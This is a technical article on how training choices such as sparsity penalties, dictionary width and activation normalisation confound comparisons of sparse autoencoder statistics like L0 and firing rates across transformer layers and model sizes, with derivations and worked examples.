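# Confounds in comparing sparse dictionary statistics across layers and model sizes

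## What sparse dictionaries measure, and why the settings matter

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations, the long vectors of numbers that the model produces for each token (a word or a piece of one). The SAE rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. Many elements respond to something a person can name. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports one for Arabic script, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

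A dictionary also lets researchers count how many elements fire on a typical token, how often each one fires, and how many never fire. Researchers compare these counts across layers or model sizes and attribute the differences to the models. This is sometimes correct, but the counts also depend on how the researcher trained the autoencoder, and a single training choice can raise a count at one layer while barely changing it at another.

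The activations usually come from the residual stream, a vector of fixed length $d_{\text{model}}$ that a transformer carries through its layers for each token. Every layer adds its output to this vector. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) describes the running sum as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with later ones.

The usual hypothesis is that a model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in this space. The vector at the token "Canada" might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America" and "starts with C". Models seem to hold far more features than $d_{\text{model}}$ by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced it by training tiny networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of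 the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition has a cost, and the cost grows with the number of features active at once. Suppose the vector is $x = \sum_j a_j w_j$, with unit directions $w_j$ and strengths $a_j$. Projecting it onto the direction of feature $i$ gives

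$$w_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$$

The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. For random directions, each squared overlap averages $1/d_{\text{model}}$, so $K$ other features of strength 1 add noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{K/d_{\text{model}}}$. In 2,000 dimensions, 20 other active features give noise of 0.1 against a signal of 1, and 500 give noise of 0.5. This is why *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) treats sparse activity as a condition for superposition to arise. Feature density, the number of the model's features active at once, therefore affects how many features a layer can represent and how accurately later layers can read them. Researchers can't observe it directly in a real model, so they estimate it from the autoencoder.

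### The autoencoder and its sparsity rules

The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into $n$ non-negative numbers $z$, and the decoder turns those numbers into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$, together with its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is one latent. A latent is active on a token when its entry is above zero. The dictionary width $n$ is the number of latents, which ranges from about 16,000 to about a million in the dictionaries of Lieberum and colleagues. They use "latent" for these learned elements and "feature" for the concepts the model is supposed to represent. Older papers, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to confuse claims about the dictionary with claims about the model.

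Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a charge for activity:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The sparsity penalty $\lambda$ controls the tradeoff between error and activity in the latents, with a higher $\lambda$ favoring less activity. Four commonly used versions of the method differ in the activation function $\sigma$ and in what, if anything, $S$ penalizes.

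Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues used the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the activations, $S(z) = \sum_i z_i$. Suppose a latent's direction is perpendicular to those of all the other active latents, and the vector contains an amount $a$ of it. Minimising $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. So the L1 penalty imposes a cut-off and shrinks every activation above it. Halving the activations and doubling the decoder columns would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers either hold the columns at unit length or, like Templeton and colleagues, multiply each activation by the length of its column before computing the penalty.

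*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Its penalty is L0, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss for every active latent, however strongly it fires. In the simplified case, switching the latent on reduces the squared error by $a^2$ and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so the cut-off is $a = \sqrt{\lambda}$ and values above it are not shrunk. Under either penalty, the cut-off is a fixed amount in the units of the activations, which matters a good deal when one layer's vectors are longer than another's.

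Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, loosened this rule by keeping the $B \times k$ largest values across a batch of $B$ tokens. The average is then $k$ per token, but their autoencoder used one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. After training, they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold, so the average can differ from $k$ on unfamiliar text.

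TopK and BatchTopK still apply a sparsity penalty implicitly. According to a derivation in *Priors in Time* (2025), TopK amounts to a separate $\lambda$ for every token, and BatchTopK to one $\lambda$ shared by the batch, each with whatever value produces the required number of active features. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the researcher instead sets $\lambda$ directly and then measures how many features are active.

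### Three counts that go by one name

"Density" refers to three different statistics in this literature, and they can move in different directions. Bricken and colleagues list "feature density" among their guides to training, where it means the number of live latents along with the percentage of tokens on which they fire. In their appendix, the same phrase means the share of tokens on which one given latent fires. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) uses density as a check for latents that never fire or fire too often.

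Mean L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and it is the usual proxy for the model's own feature density. The average hides how much the number varies between tokens, which BatchTopK allows. It also depends slightly on which tokens are counted. Bussmann and colleagues found that the start-of-text marker activates very few latents, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues exclude the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

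The firing rate $p_i$ of latent $i$ is the share of tokens on which it is active. A dictionary has $n$ of these, so the statistic is really a distribution, and researchers usually plot it as a histogram on a log scale. Its mean carries no information of its own. Adding up all the firings of all the latents and dividing by the number of tokens gives L0, and that total is also the sum of the firing rates. Hence

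$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i = \frac{\text{L0}}{n}$$

The mean firing rate is L0 divided by the number of latents. With an L0 of 64, it is 0.39% in a dictionary of 16,384 latents and 0.049% in one of 131,072. A lower mean firing rate at one layer therefore shows only that L0 is lower or the dictionary is wider.

The shape of the firing-frequency distribution carries information beyond L0. An L0 of 64 could come from 64 latents that fire on every token, or from 16,384 that each fire on one token in 256. Real dictionaries lie in between, and a few very busy latents can add substantially to L0. In the 131,072-latent dictionaries of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens. A dictionary just under that ceiling has 78 such latents, which together add at least 7.8 to L0, and L0 was below 100 in all of these dictionaries.

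A latent is live if it fires at all and dead otherwise. Finite data can't establish that a latent never fires, so the number of live latents depends on how many tokens are checked. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, while *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) counts a latent as live if it fires at least once in a batch of 512. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of firing in 512 tokens but will fire roughly a thousand times in 10 million. A dictionary of such latents would be about 5% live under the 512-token test and fully live under the 10-million-token test. Dead latents also affect the mean firing rate. If 65% of a dictionary is dead, the mean over live latents is nearly three times the mean over all latents, $\text{L0}/n$, so it matters which one a paper reports.

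### Measuring the error

None of these counts means much without the reconstruction error that goes with it, because an autoencoder can always use fewer latents by rebuilding the vector less well. Raw squared error is a poor yardstick across layers. It varies substantially with layer and model size, according to *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), since later layers tend to have larger activations. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) removes the scale by dividing by the error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

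$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Doubling every vector and its reconstruction multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by four, so the ratio doesn't change. Many papers instead report explained variance, which is one minus FVU.

Delta LM loss is how much the language model's next-token prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. It need not agree with FVU. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly comparable FVU for the residual stream and for the outputs of individual sublayers, but a consistently higher delta LM loss for the residual stream. They conjecture that a sublayer contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in its output does limited harm downstream.

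Some papers rescale the loss. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a "loss recovered" score. Setting the activation to zero raises the loss, and the score is the share of that increase that the reconstruction avoids. The size of the increase changes with the layer, which affects the score. For example, a reconstruction that raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.2 scores 98% if zeroing gives a loss of 12, but 90% if zeroing gives a loss of 4. Gao and colleagues warn that zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even poor reconstructions score well. Their largest autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2%, yet with it in place GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

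Sweeping $\lambda$ or $k$ and plotting the error at each L0 gives a sparsity-error curve for one layer, one width and one training recipe. A published L0 is one point that the researcher chose on such a curve.

### When a setting becomes a confound

Dictionary statistics depend on both the activations and the training settings. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the same middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found about 2%, 35% and 65% of them dead, which leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents. The layer was the same each time, so the increase came from the training settings. In principle, L0 can also depend on dictionary width because, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one latent per token.

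The activations also affect L0. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained JumpReLU autoencoders on artificial data with 11 features active on average, and L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties $\lambda$. L0 is harder to interpret for real models, because their true features are unknown and L0 can change a lot with $\lambda$.

Statistics that depend on settings can still be compared. If doubling $\lambda$ cut L0 by 30% at every layer, the absolute values would depend on the arbitrary choice of $\lambda$, but the ratio between any two layers would not. A confound here is any choice whose effect changes with layer or model size. Holding such a choice constant doesn't remove the confound, because the same $\lambda$ can be a mild penalty in one layer or model and a harsh one in another.

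The penalties Bussmann and colleagues used for their JumpReLU autoencoders are an example of a confound creating a difference. The team adjusted the penalty $\lambda$ to reach the same L0 targets on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and on Gemma 2 2B, a larger Google model from 2024.

| Target L0 | $\lambda$ on GPT-2 small | $\lambda$ on Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.005 |
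| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.001 |

Now imagine a researcher who trains on both models with $\lambda = 0.004$. GPT-2 small comes out at about 16 and Gemma, by interpolation, at about 35, so the larger model looks twice as dense. With $\lambda = 0.001$ the figures are about 53 and 64, and the gap shrinks to a fifth. The models are the same in both cases. (The widths differed somewhat as well, at 12,288 and 16,384 latents, which is a second reason not to credit either ratio to the models.)

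It is even easier to hide a real difference. Suppose one layer has 20 features active per token and another has 60, and a researcher trains a TopK autoencoder on each with $k = 32$. Both autoencoders will have an L0 of 32. Some of the difference should appear in the reconstruction error, but training partly conceals it. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso forced an L0 of 5 on their data with 11 active features, a dictionary of the true features had a mean squared error of 4.88. The trained autoencoder reached 2.73 by blending correlated features into single latents, so its error understated how many features it had no room for.

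## How larger activations raise the measured L0

Activation vectors usually get longer in later layers, but a given sparsity penalty imposes the same cut-off at every layer. The penalty therefore removes a smaller share of the longer vectors, and the measured L0 rises with depth even if the number of features present stays the same. The size of the effect depends on how fast the vectors grow, which varies a great deal between models.

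### How the residual stream grows

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, and recorded the norm (Euclidean length) of the residual stream at every layer. From layer 5 to layer 41, the norm grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, which compounds to $1.045^{36} \approx 4.9$. The residual stream grew faster in GPT-2 small, where its standard deviation rose from about 2 to nearly 16 in 12 layers. These averages exclude the start-of-text marker, whose norm is much larger and follows a different curve. But in some models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm fell in later layers.

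Some growth follows from addition alone. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, suppose that each layer $l$ adds an independent random vector $h_l$ of length 1. The cross terms average to zero, so the squared lengths add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{l=1}^{L} h_l \Big\rVert_2^2 = L$$

After $L$ layers the norm is about $\sqrt{L}$, and the next layer needs an output of about that size to have a comparable effect on the stream. Additions of constant size would lengthen the stream by a factor of only $\sqrt{41/5} \approx 2.9$ between layers 5 and 41, which is too little to explain GPT-2 XL. For the stream to grow steadily by 4.5% per layer, the outputs must grow in proportion to it, staying at about 30% of its length if they are perpendicular to it and 4.5% if they point the same way. Heimersheim and Turner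 found that perpendicular outputs of the sizes they measured would produce far too little growth, so the outputs must be partly aligned with the stream. The norm would shrink only if the outputs pointed against the stream, which Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, consider unlikely to happen consistently in a high-dimensional space.

A model can tolerate this growth because most current transformers are pre-norm, meaning that they rescale the stream to a standard length before each sublayer reads it. Doubling the stream's length therefore barely changes what the next sublayer computes. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes residual magnitude as "close to free" in the forward direction. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, tested this by swapping either the directions or the norms of activations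 between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping norms, measured by KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. An autoencoder on the residual stream reads the vector at its full length, before the rescaling. If L0 differs between two layers only because of that length, the difference reflects a quantity that the model mostly discards.

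Heimersheim and Turner's favoured explanation for the growth also relies on normalisation, which leaves a sublayer without direct access to an old feature's true size. The sublayer therefore can't easily erase the feature by subtracting it. It is easier to make new features 4.5% larger so that they overshadow the old ones.

Heimersheim and Turner also considered that later sublayers might produce larger outputs because the stream contains more features, a difference that normalisation doesn't hide. Longer vectors would then be a sign of greater feature density, and the higher L0 would be partly real, which would complicate any correction for norms. Their evidence points mostly to the weights instead. The weight matrices that determine what attention heads add to the stream grew with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When they fed random vectors of fixed size to the MLPs,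 the sublayers that process each token separately, the outputs also grew at the expected rate between layers 30 and 43. However, the random vectors gave much larger outputs than real activations did, and they say they do not fully understand the mechanism.

Doubling the number of equally strong, perpendicular features lengthens a vector by only 41%, so a 4.9-fold increase in length would take 24 times as many features. This is another reason to doubt that feature density accounts for most of the growth.

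### Growth differs within and between models

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much each layer adds relative to the size of the residual stream. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio held fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again in the last few layers. One reason they give is weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, which discourages later layers from growing their outputs to match the stream. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, however, the contributions of later layers were more stable, and in the 32B version the early layers contributed less than the late ones.

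After the first few layers, most layers in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B added vectors that pointed partly against the residual stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. Layers in the second half added vectors that pointed partly along the stream, which they interpret as strengthening features already there. If they are right, some of the growth in activations in later layers is close to a pure change of scale, with the same features present at greater strength. They caution that superposition complicates this interpretation.

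Architecture also strongly affects how activations grow with depth. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models with normalisation in different places and tracked the variance of the hidden state, which is roughly proportional to the square of its norm. In pre-norm models, the variance rose linearly with depth at initialisation and exponentially during training. Normalising each sublayer's output as well as its input kept the growth roughly linear, because it limits how much each sublayer can add to the hidden state. Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, two families of open models, use this arrangement.

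*The residual growth landscape* compares 43 open models with 70 million to 4 billion parameters. The ratio of the last layer's norm to the first layer's ranged from 5 in OLMo-2 to 2,747 in Qwen3-1.7B and had no detectable correlation with parameter count (rank correlation 0.04). Two models of different sizes can therefore differ widely in norm growth for reasons unrelated to size.

The survey gives a ratio of 510 for GPT-2 XL, which seems inconsistent with 4.9. The 510 figure runs from the first layer to the last, while the 4.9 figure covers only the stretch of steady growth and excludes the start-of-text marker. It isn't clear how much of the gap these differences explain. According to the survey, its values also shift with the measurement set-up. Anyone who needs the norms should measure them on the autoencoder's training tokens.

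### The rescaling result

Suppose the vectors at one layer are exactly $c$ times the vectors at another, with the same features in the same proportions. If the latent activations $z$ rebuild $x$, then $cz$ rebuilds $cx$ with the same decoder. Leaving out the biases, the loss with an L1 penalty is

$$\lVert cx - W_{\text{dec}}\,cz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i c z_i \;=\; c^2\Big[\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}\,z \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\sum_i z_i\Big]$$

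and with an L0 penalty, where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents, it is

$$\lVert cx - W_{\text{dec}}\,cz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert cz \rVert_0 \;=\; c^2\Big[\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}\,z \rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c^2}\lVert z \rVert_0\Big]$$

Making the activations $c$ times larger multiplies the squared error by $c^2$ and the sum of the latent activations by $c$, but doesn't change the number of active latents. Dividing the whole loss by $c^2$ doesn't move its minimum, so scaling the activations with the penalty coefficient unchanged is the same as dividing an L1 coefficient by $c$ or an L0 coefficient by $c^2$.

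For GPT-2 XL, with $c = 4.9$, a constant L1 penalty is effectively a fifth as strong at layer 41 as at layer 5, and a constant L0 penalty is one twenty-fourth as strong. Under either penalty, the cut-off stays fixed while the data grow, so it becomes $c$ times smaller relative to the data. The greater weakening of the L0 penalty therefore doesn't imply a larger rise in L0, but the researcher has to raise $\lambda$ more to compensate.

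This result assumes that the encoder can produce $cz$, which it can if its biases, and any JumpReLU thresholds, also grow by a factor of $c$. For the L1 penalty, it also assumes that the decoder columns have a fixed length or that the penalty accounts for their length. The derivation describes the minimum of the loss, but training may stop somewhere else because learning rates and starting values don't automatically scale with the data. Gao and colleagues note that one of their biases in theory needs a learning rate proportional to the norm of the data, but they found that a very wide range of values worked in practice.

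Activations from real layers are never exact multiples of each other, so the result covers only the difference in scale, which can be large. Lieberum and colleagues report that raw activation norms vary by multiple orders of magnitude across the layers and sites of Gemma 2. They rescale the activations before training so that one value of $\lambda$ transfers more reliably between them.

### A worked example

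If a dictionary's columns are perpendicular and of unit length, each latent can be considered separately. A vector's coefficients are the amounts of each dictionary direction it contains. With $\lambda = 4$, the L1 cut-off is $\lambda/2 = 2$ and the L0 cut-off is $\sqrt{\lambda} = 2$, so only coefficients above 2 stay nonzero under either penalty.

Suppose a vector has 200 coefficients drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1, which gives many weak coefficients and a few strong ones. With a cut-off of 2, the share that passes is $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, so L0 is about 27. If the same data are four times larger, every coefficient that was originally above 0.5 passes. That share is $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, so L0 rises to about 121.

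| Scale of the data | Penalty | Cut-off | Cut-off ÷ mean coefficient | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L1 or L0, $\lambda = 4$ | 2 | 2 | 27 |
| 4 | L1 or L0, $\lambda = 4$ | 2 | 0.5 | 121 |
| 4 | L1, $\lambda = 16$ | 8 | 2 | 27 |
| 4 | L0, $\lambda = 64$ | 8 | 2 | 27 |
| 4 | L0, $\lambda = 16$ | 4 | 1 | 74 |
| 4 | L1, $\lambda = 64$ | 32 | 8 | 0.07 |

Raising the L1 penalty 4-fold or the L0 penalty 16-fold restores the original L0 of 27. The last two rows show the effect of using the wrong power. Raising an L0 penalty only 4-fold leaves L0 at 74, nearly three times too high, while raising an L1 penalty 16-fold removes almost all active features.

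Reconstruction improves as L0 rises. Under the L0 penalty, the discarded coefficients hold 32% of the vector's expected squared length at the original scale and 1.4% at the larger scale. Both results lie on the same sparsity-error curve, and the change of scale has moved the autoencoder along it, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these numbers alone that the second layer is denser and easier to reconstruct.

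How much L0 changes depends on how many coefficients lie between the old and new cut-offs. If the vector had 30 coefficients of 5 and no others, L0 would be 30 at both scales. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, where L0 barely changed with the penalty, behaved roughly like this.

Real activations seem to be closer to the exponential case. To raise the L0 of their JumpReLU autoencoders fourfold, Bussmann and colleagues had to cut $\lambda$ 5-fold on GPT-2 small and 20-fold on Gemma 2 2B. By the rescaling result, these cuts have the same effect as making the activations $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ and $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times larger. The norm growth in the middle of GPT-2 XL exceeds both factors. If its activations responded similarly, L0 under a constant penalty could be more than four times as large at layer 41 as at layer 5 with no change in the underlying features.

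### What TopK fixes

TopK removes the effect of scale on L0. If every vector at a layer is $c$ times longer and the biases scale to match, all the latents' values grow by the same factor. Their ranking doesn't change, so the same $k$ latents stay active.

BatchTopK also fixes the average L0, but it keeps the largest latent activations across the whole batch. A token with a large norm therefore tends to get more active latents, even if its vector matches the dictionary's directions no better than other tokens' vectors do. Naihin and Stambler trained a standard BatchTopK autoencoder on one layer of Qwen3-8B and compared it with a version that scores latents mainly by direction. The standard latents with no counterpart in the other dictionary fired 22 times as much on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms as on the quarter with the smallest. So even when the mean L0 is fixed, norms can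 still affect the L0 of individual tokens and the firing rates of individual latents.

Training one dictionary on several layers at once causes a different problem. Every vector gets $k$ latents, but the training loss adds up squared errors, which are larger where the vectors are longer. Suppose activations at a late layer are 4.9 times the scale of those at an early one, so their variance is 24 times as large, and the dictionary leaves 10% of the variance unexplained at each layer. The late layer then accounts for 96% of the loss. Reducing its unexplained variance from 10% to 9% lowers the loss more than twice as much as reconstructing the early layer perfectly. Training will therefore tend to devote the shared latents to the late layer, and the early layer will look harder to reconstruct at the same L0.

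In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) used FVU as their training loss to avoid favouring the layers with the largest activations. *ReSAE* (2026) trains a separate dictionary for each of several layers and divides each layer's input by its typical size.

### A test on GPT-2

Fengyuan Hu encountered the effect of norms while training autoencoders on several layers at once with the same L1 penalty. L0 was on the order of 100 at some layers and 10 at others. Rescaling could produce a gap of that size. If the cut-off in the worked example is 3 instead of 2, an eightfold increase in scale raises L0 from 10 to 137. Heimersheim and Turner found about that much increase across GPT-2 small.

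Hu then designed a normalised autoencoder. It keeps every latent activation between 0 and 1, lets the decoder columns take any length, and adds random noise during training so that very small activations can't carry reliable information. It also multiplies each layer's penalty by the square of that layer's mean norm. The square makes sense here because the noise pushes activations towards 0 or 1, so their sum behaves much like a count of active latents. It would be the wrong correction for an ordinary L1 penalty.

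Hu trained two ordinary and two normalised runs on all the layers of GPT-2, with 100 million activations per run. In the ordinary runs, layers with larger norms tended to have higher L0, though a straight line fitted the points poorly. The normalised runs showed no statistically significant positive relationship between norm and L0. The rescaling result predicts this, but GPT-2 has so few layers that a real relationship could easily go undetected. Hu also changed the activation function, the decoder constraint and the penalty together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

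L0 still varied between layers after normalisation, rising through the earlier layers and falling towards the end. Hu conjectured that activations are more discrete near the input, where they come from individual tokens, and near the output, where the model predicts the next token. The experiment did not test this.

Hu also reported that normalisation did not visibly reduce loss recovered, although the squared error was slightly higher and training took longer to converge. A commenter objected that the comparison would be unfair if the two groups had different L0, since a higher L0 usually gives a better reconstruction. Hu replied that the mean L0 values were within a factor of two of each other, and added a comparison at layer 5 between one ordinary and one normalised run with almost the same L0, whose scores showed no observable difference. The commenter answered that a factor of two in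 L0 makes a large difference to reconstruction, and recommended comparing whole sparsity-error curves or closely matched points. The objection concerns whether normalisation worsens reconstruction, where Hu's closely matched evidence covers only one layer, and does not affect the link between norm and L0.

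## Choosing a normalisation, and what it leaves uncorrected

Researchers can stop longer vectors from weakening the sparsity penalty by rescaling each layer's activations before training. Five schemes are common. In the table, $d$ stands for $d_{\text{model}}$, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens, $\bar{x}$ is the layer's mean activation, $m$ is the average of one vector's coordinates, and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $j$. Whitening uses principal components, which are perpendicular directions $u_i$ along which the activations are uncorrelated, and $v_i$ is the variance along $u_i$.

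| Scheme | Input to the autoencoder | What it equalises | What it discards | Layer differences that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, unit mean squared norm | $x / \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert_2^2}$ | Root-mean-square norm | The layer's overall scale | Spread of norms, shared mean, dominant directions |
| Scalar, mean norm $\sqrt{d}$ | $\sqrt{d}\,x / \mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert_2$ | Mean norm | The layer's overall scale | The same three |
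| Centre and scale each vector | $(x - m\mathbf{1}) / \lVert x - m\mathbf{1}\rVert_2$ | Every token's norm | Each token's length and average coordinate | Shared mean, dominant directions |
| Standardise each coordinate | $(x_j - \bar{x}_j)/\sigma_j$ | Mean and variance of every coordinate | Relative sizes of coordinates | Correlations between coordinates, spread of norms |
| Whiten | $u_i \cdot (x - \bar{x})/\sqrt{v_i}$ | Variance in every direction | All differences in variance between directions | How sparse the activity is along each direction |

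### One scalar per layer

Dividing by a single number is the mildest correction, because it rescales the data without changing its shape. Lieberum and colleagues divide by the root-mean-square norm. After training, they fold that number into the autoencoder's weights so that the released dictionaries accept raw activations. Folding doesn't change L0, but it puts the latent activations back in raw units, so they are no longer comparable between layers.

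*Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) uses the same scalar but goes too far in describing the resulting metrics as comparable across autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) lists L0 for small models after scaling activations to a mean norm of $\sqrt{d}$, with 131,072 latents in every run. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda = 2$, L0 was 264 for the MLP activations of a four-layer model and 100 for those of a one-layer model. With $\lambda = 10$, the values were 26 and 20. So even after normalisation, the relative difference in L0 between the models depended on the penalty.

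Scalar normalisation can also remove a real difference. If one layer has four times as many active features as another, all equally strong and perpendicular, its vectors are twice as long. Dividing by the norm then halves the size of every feature at that layer relative to the other, and some of them fall below the cut-off.

### The $\sqrt{d}$ convention and model size

Anthropic chose a mean norm of $\sqrt{d}$ so that the same $\lambda$ would mean the same thing in transformers of different sizes, and gave the same reason in its Transformer Circuits Thread in January 2025. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses this scalar too. Its text reads as if every vector ended up with length $\sqrt{d}$, but its formula fixes only the average length.

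The convention makes a wider model's vectors longer. By the rescaling result, an L1 coefficient $\lambda$ at norm $\sqrt{d}$ acts like $\lambda/\sqrt{d}$ at norm 1. This is $\lambda/48$ for Gemma 2 2B ($d = 2{,}304$) and about $\lambda/60$ for Gemma 2 9B ($d = 3{,}584$), so the same coefficient is effectively 20% weaker on the larger model. An L0 coefficient acts like $\lambda/d$ instead, which makes it 36% weaker.

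A reasonable argument for the convention is that a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$ has a typical projection of 1 onto a random direction, at any width. With Anthropic's default of $\lambda = 5$, the cut-off of 2.5 is therefore always 2.5 times the typical projection onto an unrelated direction. Scaling to norm 1 instead keeps the cut-off at a constant fraction of the vector's length. Which scaling gives the fairer comparison depends on how feature magnitudes change with width.

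Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that each vector contains perpendicular features with exponentially distributed strengths. A vector has 200 features in the 2B model and, in the 9B model, either 200 or, if the number grows in proportion to $d$, 311. The penalty is $\lambda = 5$ when vectors are scaled to norm $\sqrt{d}$ and $5/48$ when they are scaled to norm 1, so the two conventions agree on the smaller model.

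| Active features, 2B → 9B | L0 at norm 1 | L0 at norm $\sqrt{d}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 → 200 | 71 → 71 | 71 → 87 |
| 200 → 311 | 71 → 85 | 71 → 110 |

If the number of features is constant, scaling to norm 1 gives the right ratio and the $\sqrt{d}$ convention creates a false 23% rise. If the number grows with $d$, the $\sqrt{d}$ convention gives the right ratio and scaling to norm 1 shrinks a true 56% rise to 20%. A measured rise from 71 to about 86 could therefore mean no extra features or 56% more. Choosing the neutral convention requires knowing how feature magnitudes scale with width, which depends partly on the number of active features, the quantity the comparison is supposed to measure.

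### Scaling tokens, coordinates or directions separately

Gao and colleagues subtract each vector's average coordinate and scale the result to length 1, so no token can dominate the loss just by being large. But a token's original length may reflect its density, meaning how many features are active, and scaling removes that information. Suppose one token has 50 perpendicular features of strength 1 and another has 200. After scaling, the strengths are 0.14 and 0.07, so a penalty with a cut-off of 0.1 would keep all 50 features of the first token and none of the second. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by using TopK, but a researcher who combined their scaling with an L1 or L0 penalty would still face it.

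*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) standardises each coordinate separately. This stops a few large coordinates from dominating, but it changes the angles between features. In two dimensions, the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are perpendicular. If the first coordinate has ten times the standard deviation of the second, standardising turns them into $(0.1, 1)$ and $(0.1, -1)$, which point in nearly opposite directions. Standardising therefore distorts a layer with dominant coordinates much more than a layer without them. It also gives the vectors a mean squared norm of $d$, so it has the same model-size problem as the $\sqrt{d}$ convention.

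The choice of normalisation can change conclusions about individual layers. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two kinds of autoencoder on standardised activations. They then swapped latent activations between languages to see which kind disturbed the model's predictions less. In the main experiment, they fed the encoders raw activations during this test. When they repeated it at six layers with standardised activations, the ranking of the two kinds reversed at three of them.

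Whitening goes furthest, but the same recipe can have different effects in different models. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_i}$ would greatly amplify directions with almost no variance, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) adds 0.0001 times the largest variance to every $v_i$. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component (PC1) holds 99.9% of the variance at the middle layer, which makes this constant about 300 times the average variance of the other components. Whitening there mainly shrinks PC1 and leaves the rest in roughly their old proportions. In Gemma 2 2B, where PC1 holds 78%, the constant is slightly smaller than the average variance of the other components, so whitening evens them out much more.

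### A few huge tokens can set the scalar

In many models, a few tokens, often including the first in the text, have enormous values in a small number of coordinates. These values, called massive activations, can make ordinary tokens at one layer look sparser than the same tokens at another.

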